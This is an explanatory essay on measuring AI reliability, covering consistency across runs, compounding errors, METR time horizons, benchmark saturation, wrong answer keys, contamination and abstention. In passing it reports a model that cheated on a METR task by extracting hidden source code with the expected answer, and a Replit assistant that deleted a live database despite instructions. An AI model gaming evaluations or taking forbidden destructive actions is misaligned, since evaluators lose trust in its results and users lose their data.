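Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, repeated longer tasks, in which a model has to use tools. They ran 15 models five times on each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web and working with files. They did the same with 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, such as issuing refunds and changing bookings. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, they define

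outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half the runs succeed. Over many runs, the first refund program would score 1 and the second 0.64.

Rabanser and colleagues found only modest consistency in every model, including the newest. They also calculated an overall reliability score from consistency, how well a model copes with changed conditions, and how well its stated confidence matches its results. This score improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, although accuracy rose a good deal. On GAIA, the reliability score barely improved.

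Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run. But their formula also gives a perfect score of 1 to a model that fails every task every time, which makes the result hard to compare with studies that count only consistent success.

### How errors add up over many steps

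An agent working on a long task has to succeed many times in a row. If it gets each step right with probability p, errors at different steps are independent, and any error ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that handles 99% of steps will fail most 100-step tasks. Raising that rate to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, lets it complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Someone who looks only at the per-step percentage could therefore overrate the original agent and underrate the improvement.

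The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions, including that errors at different steps are independent. A success rate of 99% per step means an average of one error per 100-step run, but the share of runs that succeed depends on how the errors are distributed. If any error is fatal and every run contains exactly one, no run succeeds. But if all the errors fall in 1% of the runs, for instance because the agent misunderstands the request at the start and gets every later step wrong, 99% of runs succeed.

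Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. A programming agent can run its code, see that a test fails and try again. If an agent gets 99% of steps right on the first try and corrects 90% of its errors, its success rate per step rises to 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

An agent has to notice an error before it can repair it. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made tools fail, for example by returning error messages, and found that most models coped well. Several did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. A broken tool usually produces a visible error, but a misread instruction may not. Newer models are generally better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models are worse.

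Some errors can't be repaired even if the agent notices them. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. For long tasks, the rate of errors that an agent can't or doesn't correct would be more useful to know than its overall error rate.

### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR measures success on whole tasks, so its results already account for any errors the agents repair along the way. Its agents attempt more than a hundred software tasks, usually six times each, and METR fits a curve that relates their success rate to how long each task takes a human expert. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates. These lengths are the human's working time, and agents are typically several times faster.

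According to METR results reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Requiring success 80% of the time instead of 50% therefore cut the task length by more than four-fifths.

If GPT-5 had a constant chance of a fatal error in each minute of human working time, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. The measured 80% horizon is only 25 minutes. Success must therefore fall more gradually with length than the formula for independent steps predicts, with more failures than expected on short tasks and fewer on very long ones. This fits the finding that GPT-5 always solved some tasks of about two hours and never solved others, since length is only one of the things that make a task hard.

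METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If GPT-5's error rate were constant throughout a task, its 99% horizon would be about two minutes. Extending a logistic curve through its two measured horizons, on a logarithmic scale of task length, would put it at about 30 seconds. The difference between these extrapolations shows how little the 50% horizon reveals about high reliability.

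Newer models can do far longer tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the best models had nearly reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 31 of the tasks take a person an estimated eight hours or more. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

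A model's measured time horizon can depend as much on what counts as success as on the number of long tasks. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The resulting time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts. By November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, largely because of its performance on a task about speeding up the training of a language model. The 80% horizon would be more useful for deciding how much work to leave unchecked, but GPT-5's figure of 25 minutes is far out of date as a guide to current models.

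### When repeated runs add little

Repeating a test costs money and sometimes reveals almost nothing. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, gave three models 150 requests that each required calling software tools with the right inputs. They ran every request ten times at temperature zero, a setting that removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words. One to four of the 150 requests (0.7% to 2.7%) had mixed results.

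Chen and colleagues then made small changes to the prompts, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general instruction to use the tools. They report that this caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as running the same prompt again. But the two sides of that ratio don't match. The figure for reruns describes variation in a model's total score, while the figure for changed prompts describes variation in its results on single requests. The published correlations and spreads allow a fairer comparison, the share of requests on which two runs give different results:

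| Model | Same prompt | Changed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.3% | 3.4% |

By this measure, the prompt changes mattered for two of the three models, and even for those two they affected few requests. But the changes were much milder than real rewordings. When Faghih and colleagues fully paraphrased requests from the same benchmark, the typical model got between 20% and 24% of them right in some wordings and wrong in others.

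The audit is good evidence that a developer testing single tool calls at temperature zero can save money on reruns, but it is weaker evidence about long tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, and still found only modest consistency, probably because an agent that takes one different step may then follow a different path.

The value of repeated runs also depends on what the developer wants to know. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave 5,694 safety-test prompts to a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The share of unsafe replies was 7.50% with five tries per prompt and 7.54% with 150, so the extra runs barely changed the estimate of the average. But the number of prompts that had produced at least one unsafe reply rose from 771 to 1,554. A developer who wanted to find and fix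 the dangerous prompts would have missed about half of them with five tries.

Reruns on one day can't show whether a model will behave the same way next month. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about 100 everyday tests once a day in the second half of August 2026, and the three leading models frequently swapped places in the ranking. Chance may explain much of that. But in a July trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's results appeared to worsen within days, and the researchers suspect the cause was a change to the model that OpenAI reported at the time.

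### Whether accuracy brings consistency

Developers might not need to measure consistency separately if larger, more accurate models were also more consistent. Faghih and colleagues found evidence on GSM8K that they are. In all ten comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, the reliable share rose by more than accuracy did.

In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) found a similar pattern with 100 brainteasers, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking was 80.3% accurate overall and answered 74.0% of the questions correctly in every run. For GPT-4o Mini, the figures were 39.7% and 24.0%. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the stated total of 300 responses per model implies three. If there were only three, the share of questions answered correctly in every run would probably be lower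 with ten.

A very accurate model has to be fairly consistent, whatever its size. If a model's accuracy is a, its average rate of success on all k tries is at least 1 − k(1 − a). At 99% accuracy, a model must succeed on all eight tries at least 92% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the minimum is only 20%, so two models with that score can still differ widely in consistency.

Unless accuracy is very high, higher accuracy can come with lower reliability. In Tang's results, Claude Haiku 4.5 was more accurate than GPT-5.4 (74.3% against 70.7%) but was right in every run on fewer questions (58.0% against 63.0%). Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of the model Qwen3 with a "thinking" mode switched on, which makes the model reason before it answers. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, this lowered accuracy by an average of 3.0 points and the reliable share by an average of 10.9. For the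 8B version, accuracy rose by 6.2 points while the reliable share fell by 4.4, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen a clear improvement.

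## Benchmarks near 100 percent

A model with accuracy close to 100% has to be fairly consistent, so developers have good reason to aim for it. But a benchmark becomes less informative as scores approach the maximum, and it is saturated once the best systems score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it compared six recent models on GPQA Diamond, and all six scored between 92.6% and 96.0%.

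### Differences too small to detect

Suppose each new model makes half as many errors as the one before, and researchers test them all on the same 500 questions. Chance affects the scores, because the 500 are only a sample of the questions the researchers could have asked. The standard error of the difference between two scores s₁ and s₂ on n questions is about

√(s₁(1 − s₁)/n + s₂(1 − s₂)/n)

To rule out chance with the usual 95% confidence, the difference has to be about twice as large as that.

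| Error rates of the two models | Difference in score | Difference needed to rule out chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 20 points | 5.5 points |
| 10% and 5% | 5 points | 3.3 points |
| 4% and 2% | 2 points | 2.1 points |
| 2% and 1% | 1 point | 1.5 points |

Each row shows the same relative improvement, but 500 questions are enough to detect it only in the first two. Detecting it in the last row would take about 1,100 questions.

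Researchers can get stronger evidence by comparing the models question by question, but even that wouldn't settle whether the newer model in the last row is better. The clearest possible result would be that the newer model fixes five of the older model's ten errors and makes no new ones. If the models were equally good, five changes would still all go the same way by chance one time in 16.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to 60 language benchmarks. It divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's standard error to get a ratio R, then calculated a saturation index of e^(−R²), which is 1 if the models are tied. By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

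That count depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to replace the number of questions with its square root, so that a few huge benchmarks wouldn't distort the results. GPQA Diamond's 198 questions then count as 14, and OpenAI's published scores give a saturation index of 0.93, which is very high. With all 198, the index is 0.34, which is moderate. When the researchers tried the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the ranking of the benchmarks changed little. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are most saturated than about how many are. It also found less saturation in larger benchmarks, but the formula partly guarantees that result.

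### Agreeing with wrong answers

Suppose the answer key is wrong for 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions. If a model scores 80%, the key's mistakes explain at most 20 of the 200 answers marked wrong. If a model scores 98%, only 20 answers are marked wrong, and the key's mistakes could explain all of them.

A model that knew all the right answers would score 98%, because it would disagree with the 20 wrong keys. A model that scores 99% has matched the key 990 times. At most 980 of those matches can be on questions with a right key, so at least ten must be on questions with a wrong one. If the model matched w wrong keys, it answered 990 − w of the sound questions correctly and at most 20 − w of the others. The number it truly got right is therefore at most

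(990 − w) + (20 − w) = 1,010 − 2w

If 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys, a model that answers every question correctly scores 98%. A model that scores 99% must have matched at least 10 of the wrong keys, so its true accuracy is at most 99%, and could be as low as 97% if it matched all 20. The benchmark still ranks it above the model that got everything right.

Nobody can score above 98% on this benchmark through knowledge alone. A model that scores higher may share a misconception with whoever wrote the answer key, have guessed luckily, or have been trained on the key.

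### What the audits found

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) credit Northcutt and colleagues with showing in 2021 that wrong answer keys were common in widely used test sets. Gema and colleagues later found enough of them in MMLU to change the ranking of language models.

More recent audits disagree about how many questions are faulty, partly because they count different faults. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked samples from fifteen benchmarks widely considered saturated. They gave the questions to several models and inspected every question that any model got wrong. Of 300 questions from GSM8K, they removed 26 as badly written, including one that began with ten cattle stalls and ended with twenty, and corrected the answer key for another.

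*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid as the HELM leaderboard used them. In about 28 of the 30, the automatic grading was at fault, since it can reject a right answer written in an unexpected form. Only about one had a wrong answer key. Bad questions, bad grading and wrong keys can all lower a good model's score.

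For most of the fifteen benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues traced more than half of the models' failures to faults in the benchmark, so the models were better than their scores suggested. But on most of the benchmarks, no model got everything right even after the clean-up. One question described someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asked whether "it" was the pen or the coffee. Most models got it wrong. Those models date from January 2025 or earlier, but Humanity's First Exam shows that newer ones still fail some easy questions. Vendrow and colleagues add that developers usually drop a benchmark once scores level off at 90% to 95%, so they have little incentive to fix the remaining failures.

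Land and Bikel used the answers of 114 models to nearly 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks to look for wrong answer keys. For each question, they fitted two curves relating a model's general ability to its chance of matching the key. In the first, the most able models nearly always match the key, and in the second they never do. They flagged 874 questions for which the second curve fitted better. About 81% of these, or roughly 700 questions, had a wrong key or no single right answer. That is 3% of all the questions.

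A language model made that final judgment after weighing the opinions of several strong models. Both the method and the check on it therefore depend on strong models usually being right. If they all made the same mistake, the method would flag a correct answer key, so people should review a flagged question before anyone changes it.

Land and Bikel also checked which models agreed with the wrong keys. Some of the 114 were reward models, which developers use to score other models' answers during training. One of these, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the wrong keys, compared with 38% for its peers. It was among the high scorers on one of the benchmarks. Land and Bikel suggest that test items may have leaked into its very large training set, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. The answers alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

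Even expert-written benchmarks have many faults. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of them the following month.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Leaked test items also matter more when scores are near 100%. If a model has memorised five answers it would otherwise have got wrong, its score on a 500-question test rises by one percentage point. That removes one in 40 errors for a model that would have scored 60%, but half the errors for a model that would have scored 98%.

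Leaks and faulty marking both contributed to OpenAI's decision to stop using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from real bug reports. OpenAI had built the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks. In February 2026, it announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the set, and it advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow improvement.

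OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned. In one case, any solution without a function named "get_annotation" would fail.

The 59.4% applies only to 138 tasks that were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best model's 80.9%.

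OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning for one of them mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't specify, and identified the software release that had introduced it. OpenAI concluded that a model's higher score increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark had been in its training data.

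### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

FrontierMath Tier 4 went from very hard to nearly solved in just over a year. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 private problems, or 13%. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised set.

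Some of that rise probably came from Epoch AI's June repairs, which affected 19 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems. If correct answers to those 19 could not have earned credit, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the old set, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was already more than half of that maximum.

Leaked answers are a less likely explanation. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't, the opposite of what a leak would produce, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Epoch AI has since removed seven problems from the set, so at least 13 of the held-back problems remain, and Astra can have missed at most one of them.

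Tier 4 leaves almost no room to measure improvements over Astra, and OpenAI's announcement describes it as saturated. But it still separates current models, since Claude Fable 5.1 solved 36 of the 41 problems and Claude Opus 5 solved 30. By Akhtar and colleagues' definition, Tier 4 wasn't yet saturated in September.

A score near 100% can also depend on how the testers run the model. ARC-AGI-3 puts models in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules they have to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra. It scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% in a set-up that also preserved its earlier reasoning. Both scores are valid, but the more useful one for a customer is from the set-up that more closely resembles their own software.

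### The same model on paid freelance work

Astra scores only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The benchmark consists of real freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. Progress has been fast here too. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index*, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026.

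The two benchmarks measure very different things. A Tier 4 problem is extremely hard, but it is precisely specified and has one answer that a program can check. In freelance work, an agent must produce something a client would accept, and it can fail because of a poor layout or a misread request. It makes little sense to treat either 97.6% or 21% as a measure of Astra's overall competence.

The lower figure doesn't measure general competence either, since it depends on the mix of projects. Work that needs ten minutes of correction counts as a failure, just like useless work. A company whose staff would check the work anyway might get a lot of value from an agent that scores 21%.

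### What a saturated score does support

A near-perfect score on a sound benchmark is good evidence that a model can apply the tested skill to items of that kind. Astra can solve research-level mathematics problems that have a checkable answer, at least when it can run code and use up to a million tokens per problem. Few mathematicians could do that across so many fields. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can indicate real mastery if the benchmark is valid and models' scores have levelled off near the maximum.

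Some benchmarks level off much lower because the question doesn't settle the answer. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as

R* = I(X;Y) ÷ H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the target answer before anyone sees the question, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the question removes. The ceiling is 1 for arithmetic and lower for creative writing, where the "right" answer depends on the reader. If a tenth of a benchmark's questions have two equally good answers and the key accepts only one, even an ideal model will average about 95% accuracy.

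Majumdar applied Akhtar and colleagues' index to published scores and found that saturated mathematics benchmarks had top scores near 100%, while most writing benchmarks were saturated at scores well below that. The evidence is only suggestive, since human or AI judges often score writing on scales where nobody gets full marks. But it's a reason not to treat the whole gap to 100% as remaining work.

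### One factor behind many benchmarks

There is still good evidence for taking a near-perfect mathematics score as a sign of wider competence, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and programming.

Epoch AI uses this pattern to combine 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, then chooses the values that best fit the published scores:

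expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The index can compare models that never took the same tests, and it remains useful after individual benchmarks saturate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, reports that this single number predicts benchmark scores well but can't fully describe a model.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, including four meant to resemble paid work. A single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores, and the work benchmarks didn't form a separate factor. When Zhu predicted each work benchmark from the other eleven, three factors gave only slightly better results than one. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one component accounts for 90% of the variation across 19 models and five benchmarks.

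AI results on open problems are further evidence that the rise in mathematics scores reflected real ability, because the answers could not have come from a leaked key. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI said the model was general-purpose and had not been trained specifically for mathematics. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. In August, OpenAI announced ten more results, which Quanta Magazine attributes to Astra. Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

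But the proofs don't show how often a model succeeds, because companies rarely announce their failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) calls the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". To measure a success rate, Bloom chose 68 conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours, and had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

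It would be a mistake to read 97.6% as a general success rate or 3% as a fixed limit. Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it, and Astra solved three more of the conjectures with more attempts and larger budgets. By October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the problems, listed 17 as solved. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

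### How far the common factor reaches

The common factor partly reflects the passage of time. Epoch AI points out that newer models are better at nearly everything, so a comparison that spans several years will produce high correlations. In Zhu's data, release date alone explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. Among models released close together, the ranking can easily change from one benchmark to another. Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by ten points on Tier 4 but trailed it by eight on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of difficult academic questions, with both models using tools.

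The share of variation the factor explains also depends on which models and benchmarks the researchers include. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the factor explained only about half of the variation in a larger, less complete collection of scores. A second, weaker factor distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at agent tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics.

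Epoch AI suggests that scores may rise together because one deep ability improves everything at once, or because developers are working on many separate abilities. A saturated mathematics score is evidence about untested tasks if the first explanation is right, but it is little evidence about tasks developers have neglected if the second is. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the second explanation, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence. Neither settles the question, since specialised training might also improve other skills.

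### Ranking models and predicting failures

Even a perfect common factor wouldn't reveal how often a model fails in use. Suppose three models take an exam and then do the same job:

| Model | Exam score | Share of jobs done well |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 10% |
| B | 98% | 20% |
| C | 99% | 30% |

The correlation is perfect, and one factor explains all of the variation, yet the best model fails at 70% of the jobs. If the last column were 99.1%, 99.2% and 99.3%, the correlation would be the same. Studies of the common factor normally remove information about how high the scores are at the start. Zhu, for instance, rescaled every benchmark to have the same average and spread, so the 79.4% describes differences between models, not how well any of them performs.

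The common factor is therefore good for choosing between models, especially when one is clearly ahead. It can also help predict a success rate, but only with data from the task itself. Epoch AI describes an index value on its own as "an abstract number" and converts it into expected scores with a separate curve for each benchmark. A company could do the same for its own work by running several models on a random sample of its cases, fitting a curve to their success rates, and using the curve to estimate a new model's success rate.

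Such an estimate would be least reliable near 100%, where the company most needs it. On a curve of this shape, going from 99% to 99.9% takes the same increase in capability as going from 50% to 91%. A small error in the fit could therefore make the predicted failure rate several times too high or too low. By the rule of three, the company would still need about 3,000 trials without a failure to confirm a failure rate below 0.1%.

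## What happens in the cases not covered

A company that runs 3,000 trials without a failure learns that its system rarely goes wrong, but not what happens when it does. That depends on the fallback, which is whatever takes over when the system can't handle a case.

Suppose two systems each receive 100,000 customer requests. System X answers all of them and gets 1% wrong, with no sign of error. System Y answers 95% correctly, hands 4.9% to staff, and answers the other 0.1% incorrectly. Staff make a mistake in 2% of the requests they receive.

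| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from the system | 99,000 | 95,000 |
| Wrong answers from the system | 1,000 | 100 |
| Requests handed to staff | 0 | 4,900 |
| Mistakes by staff | 0 | 98 |
| Total errors | 1,000 | 198 |

A buyer who compared only coverage would choose X (99%) over Y (95%), even though X leads to five times as many errors. X would lead to fewer errors than Y only if staff made mistakes in more than about 18% of the requests they received (900 ÷ 4,900).

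Y costs more to run. If staff spend ten minutes on each request, the total is about 817 hours, or roughly an hour for each of the 802 errors avoided. A pharmacy would probably pay for that, but a cinema selling tickets might not.

Y also has to hand over the right requests. If X passed 4,900 requests to the same staff at random, X would still make 951 errors and the staff would make another 98, for a total of 1,049, slightly more than with no staff at all.

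### Letting a system decline

Selective prediction is the study of systems that can decline to answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best way to trade errors against the cost of rejecting a case. In this field, coverage means the share of inputs that a system chooses to answer, whether rightly or wrongly, and risk is the error rate among those answers:

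coverage = answers given ÷ all inputs

risk = wrong answers ÷ answers given

X has a coverage of 100% and a risk of 1%. Y has a coverage of 95.1% and a risk of about 0.1%.

Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer, and the operator withholds any answer that scores below a threshold. Suppose a system produces ten answers with scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.94, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, and the ones at 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40 are wrong. Lowering the threshold step by step gives these results:

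| Lowest score accepted | Answers given | Wrong answers | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| 0.60 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 0.40 | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |

A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) summarizes each of its risk-coverage curves by the area under it. A smaller area means fewer errors across all levels of coverage.

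Since the operator can choose any point on the curve, comparing two systems at different points can mislead. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but the second gives right answers to 72%, compared with about 5% for the first. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to answer, because the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare models at the same coverage.

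An operator who has to choose between the two models as they stand needs to decide how bad a wrong answer is. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a score in which a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and declining earns nothing. The average score per question is

coverage × (1 − risk − τ)

With τ at 0.8, the penalty for a wrong answer is four times the reward for a right one, and the bolder model scores 0.08 while the other scores about 0.01. With τ at 0.95, the penalty is 19 times the reward, and the bolder model scores −0.04, which is worse than never answering. The two models score the same when the penalty is about 8.4 times the reward.

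### When confidence is a poor guide

The shape of a risk-coverage curve depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so a better score can make the same model much more useful. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen-7B, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With a score based on the probability the model assigned to its own wording, an operator who would accept a 10% error rate could use fewer than 1% of the answers. The operator could use 46% when the score came from having the model check its own answers.

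Self-checking did less well on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. At 80% coverage, it lowered the error rate only from 44% to 40%, while a simpler score lowered it to 38%. If a model has learned a misconception, it will probably mark its own wrong answer as correct.

An operator who picks a threshold without testing it also needs well-calibrated scores, meaning that answers scored 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. If they are right only 70% of the time, an operator who accepts every answer scored 0.9 or higher may expect at most one error in ten and get nearly three. Testing the threshold on a sample of answers already known to be right or wrong solves this problem, as long as later requests resemble the sample.

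The risk measured in a test can be far too low once unfamiliar requests arrive. Suppose an operator chooses a confidence threshold that gives 80% coverage and 1% risk, meaning that the system answers 80% of requests and 1% of those answers are wrong. Later, 5% of requests are of a new kind. The system is just as confident about these and answers 80% of them, but 40% of those answers are wrong. Overall risk rises to about 3% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%), but an operator who monitors only coverage won't notice because it stays at 80%. The fallback may therefore miss rare and unlisted cases, because the system may answer them instead of handing them over.

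### Do language models decline the right questions?

Language models often answer when they should decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Larger models were little better at declining. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects of much of that training.

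One likely cause is how developers score models. As *Jais 3* (2026) explains, most benchmarks reward only right answers. A guess is sometimes right, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model scores highest by always guessing.

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions from the company Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers. Its main index is, in effect, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At its launch in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a score of 54.

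Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but an index of only 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined about 10%. It guessed on roughly two-thirds of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Gemini's accuracy was at most 66%, so its index of 54 implies that it answered at most 12% of the questions wrongly and guessed on at most about a third of those it couldn't answer correctly. A company that chose between them by accuracy would pick the one that gives more wrong answers.

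*Jais 3*, which introduces a family of Arabic-centred models, reports an even wider range on another set of factual questions. When the Jais models couldn't answer correctly, they mostly declined to answer, while two of the three leading models tested for comparison nearly always guessed. The developer ran these tests itself, but the results suggest that language models can avoid guessing.

A model that abstains often may still fail to abstain when it should. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the options, abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. The researchers then replaced the right answer with a wrong one, so that abstaining was the only correct response. Abstention rates rose by just five percentage points on average,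 and by 11 at most.

Whether a model declined to answer depended far more on its general tendency to abstain than on whether a right answer was available. This doesn't quite prove poor judgment, because a model that could only guess at the original question would have no basis for detecting that the right answer had been removed. But a model that abstained on 0% of the original questions almost certainly guessed on some of them.

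Zhang and colleagues measured the quality of the choice by checking what share of the withheld answers would have been wrong. Across three open models and three sets of questions, the share was 59% with a basic confidence score and 85% with a score based on how much several sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning.

The improvement considerably lowers the error rate among the answers given. Suppose a model would get 30 of 100 questions wrong, and the operator withholds 20 answers. If 59% of the withheld answers are wrong, about 18 errors remain among the 80 answers given, an error rate of 23%. If 85% are wrong, 13 errors remain, an error rate of 16%. Withholding answers at random would leave the error rate at 30%.

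Zhang and colleagues also tested a training method called TruthRL, which gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. At the same coverage, it was no better at choosing which answers to withhold than the best confidence score (84% against 85%). Its lower risk came from giving more right answers. TruthRL also takes some control away from the operator, because the share of questions the model answered barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for refusing. An operator who uses a confidence threshold can have the system answer fewer questions about drug doses than about opening hours without retraining the model.

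### Coverage as the chance of recovery

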